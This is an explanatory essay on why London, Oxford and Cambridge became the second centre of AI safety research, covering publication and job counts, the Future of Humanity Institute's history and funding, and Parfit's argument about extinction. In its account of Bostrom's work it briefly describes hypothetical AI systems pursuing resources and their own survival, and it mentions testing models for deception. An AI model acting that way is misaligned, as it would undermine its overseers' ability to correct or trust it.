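# Why Britain became the second centre of AI safety research

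## What AI safety research is, and whether Britain ranks second in it

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. That harm could come from misuse, such as a criminal group using an AI system to attack a power grid, or from a system more capable than its developers pursuing goals they never meant it to have. Technical researchers test new systems for dangerous abilities, try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network mean, and look for ways to train systems that do what their developers intend. Governance researchers study the laws, company policies and international agreements that could keep the technology under control.

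Two ideas from outside computer science, existential risk and effective altruism, shaped the field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that no later generation could overthrow, even if most people survived it. Many of the first people to work on AI safety did so because they thought advanced AI might cause a catastrophe on this scale. A good number of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement with some of its roots in Oxford, whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Effective altruists at first gave mostly to global poverty charities, but some later decided that reducing existential risk would do more good.

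A centre here means a place where enough of a field's organisations, employers and funders are close together that newcomers move there to join it. The largest centre of AI safety research is the San Francisco Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Both are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable AI models. People in the field usually name London, Oxford and Cambridge as the next largest cluster.

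The British history begins in 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, started in London in 2010, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on frontier AI. That November it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a comparison of national institutes, dates AISI from the April announcement. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024. Governments held further summits in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the French hosts turned the Paris programme towards innovation and investment and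 almost entirely removed the discussion of risk. Britain renamed AISI the AI Security Institute that same month.

### Counting papers

Britain ranked fourth in published AI safety research from 2019 to 2024, according to the widest count, which comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University in Washington. ETO credits a country with an article whenever at least one author works for an organisation there.

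| Country | AI safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | outside the top ten |

Germany published 117 more articles than Britain, a lead of less than 5%. Britain has more highly cited articles than Germany, but only about a third as many as China. ETO defines these as the most-cited tenth of each year's output. Per head, the British figure is roughly level with Canada's and below Australia's. British output also grew more slowly than Germany's or Canada's over these years. ETO's lists of the ten most prolific organisations include the Technical University of Munich and the German engineering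 firm Bosch, but no British university or company.

Britain did a little better in the previous edition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, placed it third, ahead of Germany, and listed Oxford among the ten organisations with the most highly cited articles. The difference is not good evidence of a decline, because the figures vary so much between editions. The American share of all articles was 40% in the first edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022. It was 30% in the next and is now 21%. The first and latest periods share four of their six years, so real changes in who does the research can hardly explain such a steep fall. Changes in the database, the classification or the number of articles with usable affiliations presumably explain much of it. Compared with these changes, a gap of 117 articles is too small to mean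 much. It could depend on how the database classifies papers from DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American parent.

The larger difficulty is what ETO counts as safety. *How we define AI safety tools* describes the method. Staff defined safety research, roughly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. Analysts then judged by hand whether each article in a sample fit the definition. The team assembled simple rules, many of them keyword matches, that predicted those judgments, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out fit the definition. The team used the rules to label more articles, trained a classifier on these rough labels, and ran it over every English-language AI article in ETO's database.

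ETO made the definition broad on purpose. It includes bias, explainability and robustness, so a paper on keeping diagnostic software accurate when a hospital changes its scanners would normally qualify, though few people who do such work would say they are trying to prevent a catastrophe. The definition also leaves out some work that the AI safety field regards as its own. Research agendas and normative arguments about ethics do not ordinarily count. Papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify, and so is public policy research, even when it discusses AI safety. As an example of an exclusion, ETO gives an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain kinds of government. FHI and the Cambridge centre wrote a great deal of this kind of work, so the count probably understates Britain's output more than Germany's, though nobody seems to have measured by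 how much.

A broad count also seems to mix two groups of researchers who mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. One group of papers dealt with safety (deceptive behaviour, highly capable systems and existential risk) and the other with ethics (present harms and social bias). More than 80% of collaborations were within a single group. ETO's definition covers much of both, so a country could rank high in its table because of researchers who have no contact with the AI safety field.

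*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 project, uses a narrower definition but has no table of countries. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. With fairness, reliability and explainability in separate categories, 2,328 papers remained as AI safety proper. ETO credits Britain alone with more articles than that. The comparison is loose because ETO also covers journals and many other conferences, but it gives an idea of how much more broadly ETO defines AI safety.

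The same project identified the organisation that led each paper, where it could. MATS, a fellowship programme with sites in Berkeley and London, led 48. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, the most of any organisation, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. DeepMind has staff in several countries, so not all of its papers are British. The method also favoured Mila over companies, because a co-author or mentor from Mila could be enough to make it the lead. Roughly three quarters of the papers are missing from the ranking, because only about 600 had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list. Only 26 papers were on policy, because governance researchers rarely submit to these conferences. On this evidence, Canada has as good a claim as Britain to be a leading producer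 of technical papers.

### Counting jobs, fellowships and offices

Britain's rank depends on how many people work in the field there, so the obvious evidence would be a headcount by country. None seems to have been published, though several partial counts come close.

The only direct comparison of cities is small and rather old. In *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF*, an undated discussion on the web forum LessWrong, probably from 2023, a participant filtered the 80,000 Hours job board by location. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism in Oxford, and its board is the usual place to look for work in AI safety. Of 112 roles in safety and policy, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 in London and 35 elsewhere or remote. Another participant complained that nearly every position seemed to require a move to one of the two cities. The discussion does not break down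 the remaining 35 roles. A good part of them could have been in Washington, where much AI policy hiring takes place, and Washington might even have matched London. Because of its British roots, 80,000 Hours may also hear of British vacancies sooner than others.

Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed advertisements from the same board from March 2023 to March 2026. She sorted them by skill and type of employer, but gave no table of cities. Public institutions advertised 386 roles, of which AISI posted 215, more than all the other institutions combined. The others were mostly American and British, with a few in Singapore, Australia and the European Union. AISI, a British government body, advertised nearly as many roles on the board as the frontier lab Anthropic, which posted 253, the most of any AI company. Advertisements are an imperfect guide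 to jobs, since employers sometimes post a role twice or fill it without posting it, and the data cover only what 80,000 Hours chose to list.

Fellowships are short programmes that turn students and career-changers into safety researchers. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships. His rough estimate, which he called directional, was that 80% were still working in AI safety. He did not record which country they worked in, so the data cannot settle whether Britain ranks second, but the programmes' locations give some indication of where people train. GovAI (118 alumni) and Pivotal (67) now run their fellowships in London, and ERA (84) runs its in Cambridge. Together they account for about two in five of the alumni. MATS, the largest programme with 218, began in Berkeley. It ran part of its 2024 extension in London, where fellows visited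 DeepMind to discuss their projects with its safety researchers, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. *MATS Autumn 2026*, a programme listing, offers applicants a choice between the two cities. Clay called his selection of programmes somewhat arbitrary, and he found people through what they had posted on LinkedIn. Even so, it is hard to think of a third city that would come close to Berkeley and London as a place where fellows train.

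People in London most often cite the presence of frontier labs as the measure. Fox, Brozowski, Murray and colleagues, in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, called London the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI labs had offices, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. LISA is a shared office for safety researchers that opened in September 2023. Its early tenants included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. LISA's founders were making a case for support, and their claim is now out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all had offices in Paris too by 2026, according to a 150sec comparison of European cities.

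London's AI offices are large, however. OpenAI has confirmed that London will house its biggest research and engineering hub outside the United States, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Anthropic took 158,000 square feet near King's Cross, enough to raise its London capacity from 200 staff to 800, according to TechRound's *Is London Becoming the World's Next AI Capital?*. The same article reports about 758 AI companies in London, more than in Paris and Berlin combined, and TNW's *US AI giants are colonising London* describes the city as the most important AI hub outside the United States. None of these figures separates safety staff from other employees. A lab may open an office of several hundred people to sell software and write code, with only a small safety team.

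Figures for floor space devoted to safety work alone are harder to find, but one recent lease is informative. La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026) reported in December that LISA had agreed to take six floors, totalling 82,000 square feet, and planned to move in 2027. OpenAI's new London office is only slightly bigger, at 89,000 square feet. At the density Anthropic plans for its own staff, LISA would have room for about 400 people, though some of the space will surely go to events, and some is meant for organisations that do not exist yet. Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, reported in October that Nvidia was investing $250 million in British AI safety research. Both developments come too late to explain how Britain got its position, but they suggest that investors and tenants expect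 it to last.

Two sources give evidence of Britain's reputation. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, says AISI has a "unique position", respected by both American and European officials, but notes that it cannot impose decisions on companies. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, an older survey of people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, found that 35% of those asked put their chance of moving to Britain within three years above one in four. The figure was nearly 60% for the United States, 28% for Canada and 10% for China. Britain interested researchers of many backgrounds, whereas France appealed mainly to people who had grown up in or near it. The survey covered AI researchers in general, few of whom worked on safety.

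### In what sense Britain is second

China ranks second in published research, while Britain competes for third place with Germany on a broad definition and with Canada on a narrow one. Britain's claim to second place rests instead on the number of organisations, jobs and training places devoted to AI safety within reach of a single city. London comes after San Francisco in the one available count of vacancies by city, hosts one of the two sites of the largest fellowship, and has the government institute that recruits most heavily. No other city outside the United States appears near the top on all of these. Still, people in the field repeat the ranking more confidently than the evidence warrants.

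ETO puts China well ahead of Britain, even though its database omits articles that appeared only in Chinese. The figures on jobs and fellowships come from English-speaking networks with little reach into Chinese institutions. Counting dedicated staff in Beijing and Shanghai on equal terms might narrow or remove Britain's lead in staff numbers. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Britain has the largest cluster outside the United States among the organisations that recruit from one another internationally, share funders and send people to the same fellowships.

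The question is therefore why the people and organisations that set out to prevent an AI catastrophe gathered in London, Oxford and Cambridge. General strength in AI research doesn't explain this, because several other rich countries also had the scientists. Germany publishes as much as Britain on the broad definition, and an institute in Montreal leads as many conference papers as DeepMind.

### How to test an explanation

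People have offered five explanations for Britain's place in AI safety research: Oxford moral philosophy, donors' choices, DeepMind's presence, the English language together with close ties to Berkeley, and a receptive government. All are plausible. Because all five conditions now hold at once, looking at Britain today cannot show which of them mattered, but four tests can help.

A cause has to come before its effect, and some of the proposed causes of Britain's position came late. A government institute that opened in 2023 cannot be the reason researchers were already moving to Oxford in 2015, although it may well be the reason others moved to London in 2024.

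Comparing Britain with other countries can show whether a supposed cause produces the same result elsewhere. Paris now has offices of the same American companies as London, and Montreal has long had first-rate AI researchers. If either condition were enough by itself, that city should have developed a safety cluster of similar size. But Germany, France and Canada provide only three comparisons, and each differs from Britain in many ways, so a cause that failed to produce the same result there may still have been important in Britain, even though it was not sufficient by itself.

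Tracing means looking for specific decisions, such as a founder who chose London over Berkeley and gave a reason, or a donor who made a grant to one university and turned down another. Fox and colleagues, for example, listed their reasons for putting LISA in London, among them the nearby labs, the government's evident interest, and immigration rules that suited foreign researchers better than American ones. They also mentioned people who wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. Statements like these are the closest thing to direct evidence, but they should be discounted somewhat, because people raising money for a project in London have a reason to praise London.

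The last test is whether removing a cause did visible damage to the cluster, as it should have if the cluster still depended on it. Oxford's closure of FHI in 2024 comes close to such an experiment. Path dependence, in which small early events fix a later outcome that could have gone otherwise, complicates the result. An institute may have been indispensable in 2005 and replaceable by 2024, once its former staff had founded organisations of their own. If the cluster survived a removal, that shows only that it no longer needed the cause by then. Calling a cause necessary is a stronger claim, that Britain would not have become the second centre without it.

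The history can be divided into three periods, and the answer may differ between them. In the founding period, from 2005 to 2014, the British field consisted of a few academics in Oxford and Cambridge and a young company in London, with little money or public attention. In the growth period, from 2015 to 2022, large donors began funding the field, above all the American funder Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), and specialised organisations and training programmes multiplied. The government period began in 2023 with the taskforce and the Bletchley summit. Oxford philosophy is most plausible as a cause in the founding period, donors in the growth period, and the British state only in the government period. DeepMind was present for nearly all of this time, so its contribution is harder to date than the others.

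## The explanation from Oxford moral philosophy

On this explanation, AI safety research took root in Britain because philosophers at Oxford had already worked out why preventing human extinction should be a priority. Most moral philosophy deals with what people owe to their contemporaries, but several Oxford philosophers also wrote about people who do not exist yet, and about how much weight to give to very large numbers of them. Anyone who accepted their conclusions had a reason to worry about advanced AI long before most people thought it likely, and many who did lived in Oxford. Supporters of this account can point out that one small city produced FHI in 2005, then effective altruism and its first organisations between 2009 and 2011. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, quotes a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who called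 effective altruism one of the biggest successes of applied philosophy in perhaps a century.

### Parfit's argument about extinction

The central argument comes from Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at All Souls College. On the last pages of his main work, *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was very much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, though he believed most people would think the opposite.

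This looks wrong if we count only deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one adds only 80 million. But survivors can have descendants. Parfit pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. If 1% of people survived the war and could rebuild, most of that history could still happen.

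Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. The first was classical utilitarians, who, like the nineteenth-century Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness. They would count all the happiness that extinction prevents. The second group cares little about sums of happiness and more about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would agree because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in the future. Parfit had particular hopes for ethics, which few people had studied systematically without religious assumptions before about 1960. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, objects that Parfit relies too heavily on this hope, and argues that the loss of art, science and human relationships is a better argument for the same conclusion.

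This passage compares outcomes and leaves out probabilities. A common way to value an uncertain benefit is to multiply its size by its probability, which gives its expected value. This can make even a small risk of extinction a priority. Suppose ten billion people live in each century and humanity lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries. The future then contains 10¹⁷ people. A research project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 10¹¹, or 100 billion, lives in expectation. By this measure, it would do 100,000 times as much good as a health programme certain to save a million people today. If humanity could expect to last only a million years, the research would still do 100 times as much good.

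Nick Bostrom, who later founded FHI, extended the reasoning to the pace of technology in a 2003 paper called "Astronomical Waste". Sandberg, one of the institute's first researchers, describes the argument in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). A civilisation that spread through space could support an enormous amount of happiness, so a utilitarian might want to get there as fast as possible, but delay would lose far less of that happiness than extinction would. If the future lasts a billion years, a thousand-year delay loses one millionth of it, which is no worse than a one-in-a-million increase in the risk of losing it all. Someone who accepts this should be willing to wait a long time for a powerful technology if waiting slightly improves the odds of surviving it.

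Philosophers dispute nearly every step. Some deny that creating a happy person benefits anyone, because a person who never exists misses nothing. On that view, which Parfit considered defensible, most of the 10¹⁷ lives would not count. Simply adding up happiness also leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourishes. He wanted to avoid this conclusion but admitted that he had not found a theory that did so while solving the other problems in his book. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* also notes that the case for working on existential risks holds only if the work reliably reduces them, and nobody can measure a change of one in a million.

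Who believed the argument and where they lived, though, matter more for explaining where the field grew than whether the argument is sound. People outside Oxford held the idea too. Other writers on nuclear war in the 1980s also argued that counting only the dead leaves out most of the loss, and McMahan (1986) made the effect on future generations part of his case about nuclear deterrence. Oxford was different because, some twenty years later, people there started organisations to act on the idea.

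### The people who acted on it

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Oxford. That year the university gained the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, run by Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement. Savulescu told Bostrom that James Martin, a wealthy technology writer, was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom put his case to the university's fundraising office, and part of Martin's gift paid for FHI. In its first years the institute developed within and alongside the Uehiro Centre, in the same office building.

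Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who joined FHI in January 2006, lodged in Parfit's house with Bostrom, who had the main bedroom and collected the rent. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough 2025) reports that Parfit slept in a cubbyhole and went back and forth to his college at odd hours. The arrangement shows how small this circle was, though it doesn't prove that Parfit influenced his lodgers.

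Toby Ord is a better example of moral philosophy leading to action. He trained as a computer scientist before moving to philosophy, and was one of Bostrom's first choices for FHI. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer had argued that anyone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child nearby should also give the price of the coat to save a child far away. Ord took this literally. He compared health programmes in poor countries and found that their cost-effectiveness varied by several orders of magnitude, so a careless choice could lose 99% of the possible benefit. He then pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance.

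In 2009 an acquaintance introduced Ord to William MacAskill, a graduate student with similar views, and the two talked for five hours. MacAskill then helped Ord found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. According to *History of effective altruism*, 64 people joined in the first year and together pledged $21 million. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, first called High Impact Careers. Both groups soon needed a legal entity that could employ staff. MacAskill's chapter *The Definition of Effective Altruism* dates the movement's name to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people voted on what to call the new charity and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism.

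Ord also worked at FHI, which connected the new movement to the institute's research. Sandberg says effective altruists took up existential risk and humanity's long-term future partly from FHI, while FHI's researchers learned to choose subjects by asking where their own work would make the most difference. This explanation fits the record well for effective altruism, because MacAskill and Ord were moral philosophers who met in Oxford, drew practical conclusions from a philosophical argument, and set up organisations where they already lived.

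### How FHI came to work on AI

The explanation fits FHI less well. The institute spent its early years on the ethics of human enhancement. From 2006 to 2008 it worked with the Uehiro Centre on its first major project, an EU-funded study of technologies for improving human thinking. Apart from Bostrom, FHI had only three salaried researchers, and according to Sandberg they sometimes had to write on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks. AI was one of several topics, and the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on the dangers of AI.

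By 2010 the work on enhancement was ending, and FHI's staff had begun to think that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI was growing too long. Controlling a system much more intelligent than its makers, especially one that could improve itself, was a far larger problem than he had expected. The chapter became a long research project, and then a separate book.

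By 2013 AI had become one of FHI's main subjects. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011. Participants received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the new company DeepMind, spoke. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. A second conference followed in December 2012, alongside an academic meeting on artificial general intelligence. In 2013 the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the main lecture at another Oxford conference, on the philosophy and theory of AI.

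Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and it became a bestseller. Much of its argument rests on two ideas that he and Armstrong had worked out in earlier papers. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so there is no reason to expect a very intelligent machine to be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals would still tend to pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a system whose only task is to increase a paperclip factory's output and that ends up turning the Earth into paperclip factories.

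These ideas owe little to Oxford ethics. Bostrom had studied philosophy, mathematics and AI at Gothenburg, and then physics and computational neuroscience. In 1997 he wrote a paper estimating that computers might have enough power for human-level AI between 2004 and 2024. The following year he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, for people who want to use technology to radically extend human lives and abilities, and by 2001 he was writing about existential risks. He and Sandberg already shared a background in the Extropians, an online transhumanist community to which Yudkowsky also belonged. Bostrom therefore held his main concerns before he had any long connection with Oxford, and he hired at least one colleague who shared them.

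Oxford's moral philosophers could still have mattered in a narrower way, by supporting ideas that came from elsewhere. Savulescu passed on the news about Martin's money, and his Uehiro Centre gave FHI a place to start. People at the centre also regarded strange questions about the distant future as a proper part of practical ethics, which helped. A philosophy department with no interest in applied subjects might well have turned Bostrom away.

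### The conflict with the faculty

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) formally belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which eventually became its main obstacle. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

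Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. FHI found it almost impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy, a serious handicap for an institute that worked on AI and pandemics. Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid forecasting project, told Ough that a donor had offered money to expand it, but that the university's rules made the grant too hard to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions.

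Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined FHI as an administrator in 2011 and stayed about four years, tells the story differently. He wrote that "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", mostly over matters that had little to do with its intellectual independence. When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him once a month and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted, though it sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife. Ó hÉigeartaigh left well before the freeze, and he accepts that relations might by then have been too bad for this approach to work.

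Other insiders had similar complaints. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's training programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter to Bostrom, he praised him as a thinker but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty without Cotton-Barratt's involvement, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year. Among many petty irritations, FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received. Sandberg concedes that the institute put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would come across.

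Bostrom's reputation suffered in January 2023, when he published and apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and regarded his apology as sincere. The affair helped critics who connected FHI's ideas with eugenics, an accusation that appears in the headline of Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. But it cannot have started the conflict between FHI and the university, because the hiring freeze was already more than two years old. In an online discussion, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone the university had consulted about FHI's future before the email came out described relations as already highly dysfunctional. Another participant sympathised with Oxford, saying that some of FHI's later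 work looked more like campaigning than research.

Blame is hard to divide because almost all the evidence comes from people who worked at FHI. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university gave him only a short statement about reviewing its research structures. The former staff's accounts are largely compatible, though. FHI had grown larger than the faculty responsible for it and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said the faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in a more conventional academic style, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. This suggests that Oxford's philosophers objected more to how FHI worked than to its subject.

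The conflict also affects how much credit "Oxford moral philosophy" deserves. By most accounts the faculty took little pride in FHI or in effective altruism. A few individuals, such as Savulescu, helped, and the university was decentralised enough for unusual projects to find room in it. In the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef, full of small holes where colourful fish can hide and thrive.

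FHI's decline did little visible damage to the British cluster. AISI and the London office LISA both opened in 2023, when FHI could barely hire. Britain's position no longer depended on FHI by then, though this does not show whether it did in 2010.

### Arguments, prestige and recruits

People who credit Oxford philosophy often merge three claims that rest on different evidence: that Oxford gave the field its arguments, that it brought prestige, and that it provided the recruits.

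Oxford philosophers contributed to the arguments, but that explains little about where the research centre formed. People anywhere could read Parfit, whose book The New York Review of Books credits with launching population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist. Philosophers in many countries now work on it. Singer taught at Princeton from 1999, and the Australian National University had J. J. C. Smart, one of the best-known utilitarians of the twentieth century. At Rutgers, in New Jersey, Nick Beckstead wrote a doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future, then took a job at FHI. None of these three universities produced a comparable centre, so a strong group of consequentialists, philosophers who judge actions by their results, was evidently not enough. Such a group may still have helped in Oxford, which also had a founder who wanted to build an institute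 and a donor willing to pay for one.

The arguments about AI itself had even less to do with Oxford's moral philosophers. Sandberg says FHI formalised ideas that people in the young AI safety community were already discussing, much of it online. Ough writes that Yudkowsky had no university post, and that Bostrom brought his unorthodox ideas into academia by writing a paper with him. FHI's staff later began publishing at AI conferences because many AI practitioners doubted that safety research was real science.

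Prestige is therefore a more convincing part of the explanation, at least for the founding period. In 2005 a warning about superintelligent machines sounded like science fiction, and an Oxford address made it harder to dismiss. Bostrom joked about this in a 2018 poem that portrays FHI's researchers as superheroes whose costumes blend in with the scholars' gowns. FHI's staff later spoke to Parliament, and Bostrom addressed a United Nations meeting in 2015. No one can say how many of those invitations the same people would have received at a less famous university. But the prestige belonged to the university as a whole, and Cambridge and Princeton could offer just as much, so prestige alone cannot explain why the field grew in Britain.

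The best evidence on recruits comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020. Most of the roughly 200 respondents were involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future, which includes much of AI safety. Eli Rose, who conducted the survey, reports that seven influences stood out across several measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and student groups, FHI, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. Four of the seven came out of Oxford. The student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together accounted for 40% to 55% of the influence that respondents attributed to all effective altruism groups, including those outside universities.

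Few of these recruits came to the field through Oxford's philosophy teaching alone. In Open Philanthropy's data, 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics at some level. About 8% had taken a first degree at Oxford, 8% at Cambridge and 7% at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Since MIT is much smaller, its undergraduates were about twice as likely to end up in the sample. Oxford was popular for graduate study, probably in part because FHI and the Global Priorities Institute were there. The city seems to have attracted people who already had degrees, more through its new organisations than through its lecture courses.

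The sample has obvious biases. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whom its staff and advisers knew and thought promising, and it also funded FHI. Most of the influences date from 2015 to 2018, so the survey is better evidence about the growth period than about the years when Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill were starting out. By 2017 the grants to FHI were large, which makes it difficult to separate Oxford's ability to recruit from the effect of the money that paid for the jobs.

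## The explanation from donors' choices

Another explanation is that donors happened to pay for this research in Britain when almost nobody else would pay for it anywhere. Sandberg makes this argument about FHI. He writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a known track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI started with none of these. He finds it surprising that the institute ever opened, and says the role of its first donor, James Martin, "cannot be overstated". On this view, Bostrom could have kept writing about existential risk at Oxford without Martin, but could not have hired others to work on it.

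### James Martin's gift

Martin studied physics at Oxford, joined IBM in 1959 and later started several technology consulting firms, according to an obituary from Middlebury College. His 1977 book on how computers would change society earned a Pulitzer nomination. By the 2000s he was rich, lived on his own island in Bermuda, and thought humanity faced a "make or break century". The Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting group, quoted him urging leading thinkers to work on problems "which could threaten the future of humanity itself".

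He had already founded an Oxford institute on science and civilisation in 2004, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2007), which gave him an award for FHI's work. His gift to the university in 2005 was much larger. Newman (2010), in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*, puts it at $100 million. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, puts it at more than £70 million, which would have been over $120 million at the time, and calls it the biggest benefaction in Oxford's history. The money created the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which had a small central staff and a changing set of research institutes, including FHI. FHI's share was enough to pay a few people for three years.

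Nobody disputes the gift or the School's support for FHI, but how Bostrom came to benefit is less certain. The account of Savulescu's tip and Bostrom's approach to the fundraising office presumably comes from the memories of people involved. According to institute lore, Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors, and Bostrom captivated him by explaining existential risk and transhumanism. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, and he no longer remembers which dinner happened when. Martin died in 2013, so only second-hand versions remain. Whichever account is right, Bostrom could ask for funding because he already held a post at the university Martin had chosen.

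Martin supported an institute with a broad interest in the future, without setting out to pay for AI safety research. His School renewed its support, and Martin argued for FHI when he visited Oxford. Their support gave Bostrom time to move from human enhancement to AI. Sandberg concludes from FHI's history that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum.

### FHI's income

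FHI was a cheap institute for most of its life. Sandberg gives these figures for its main sources of money:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Private donor, supplementing that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
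| Other private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | up to £13.3 million |

The first five rows add up to about £4.4 million for roughly the first decade, or nearer £4.2 million if the £760,000 already includes the supplementary gift, which is possible. Either way, the School provided almost three-fifths of the money. Its first grant came to less than £200,000 a year, but FHI had little other income in those years beyond research grants and some private gifts. Amlin's money arrived only in 2013. If the School had declined to renew in 2008, FHI would probably have closed or shrunk to Bostrom and one or two colleagues.

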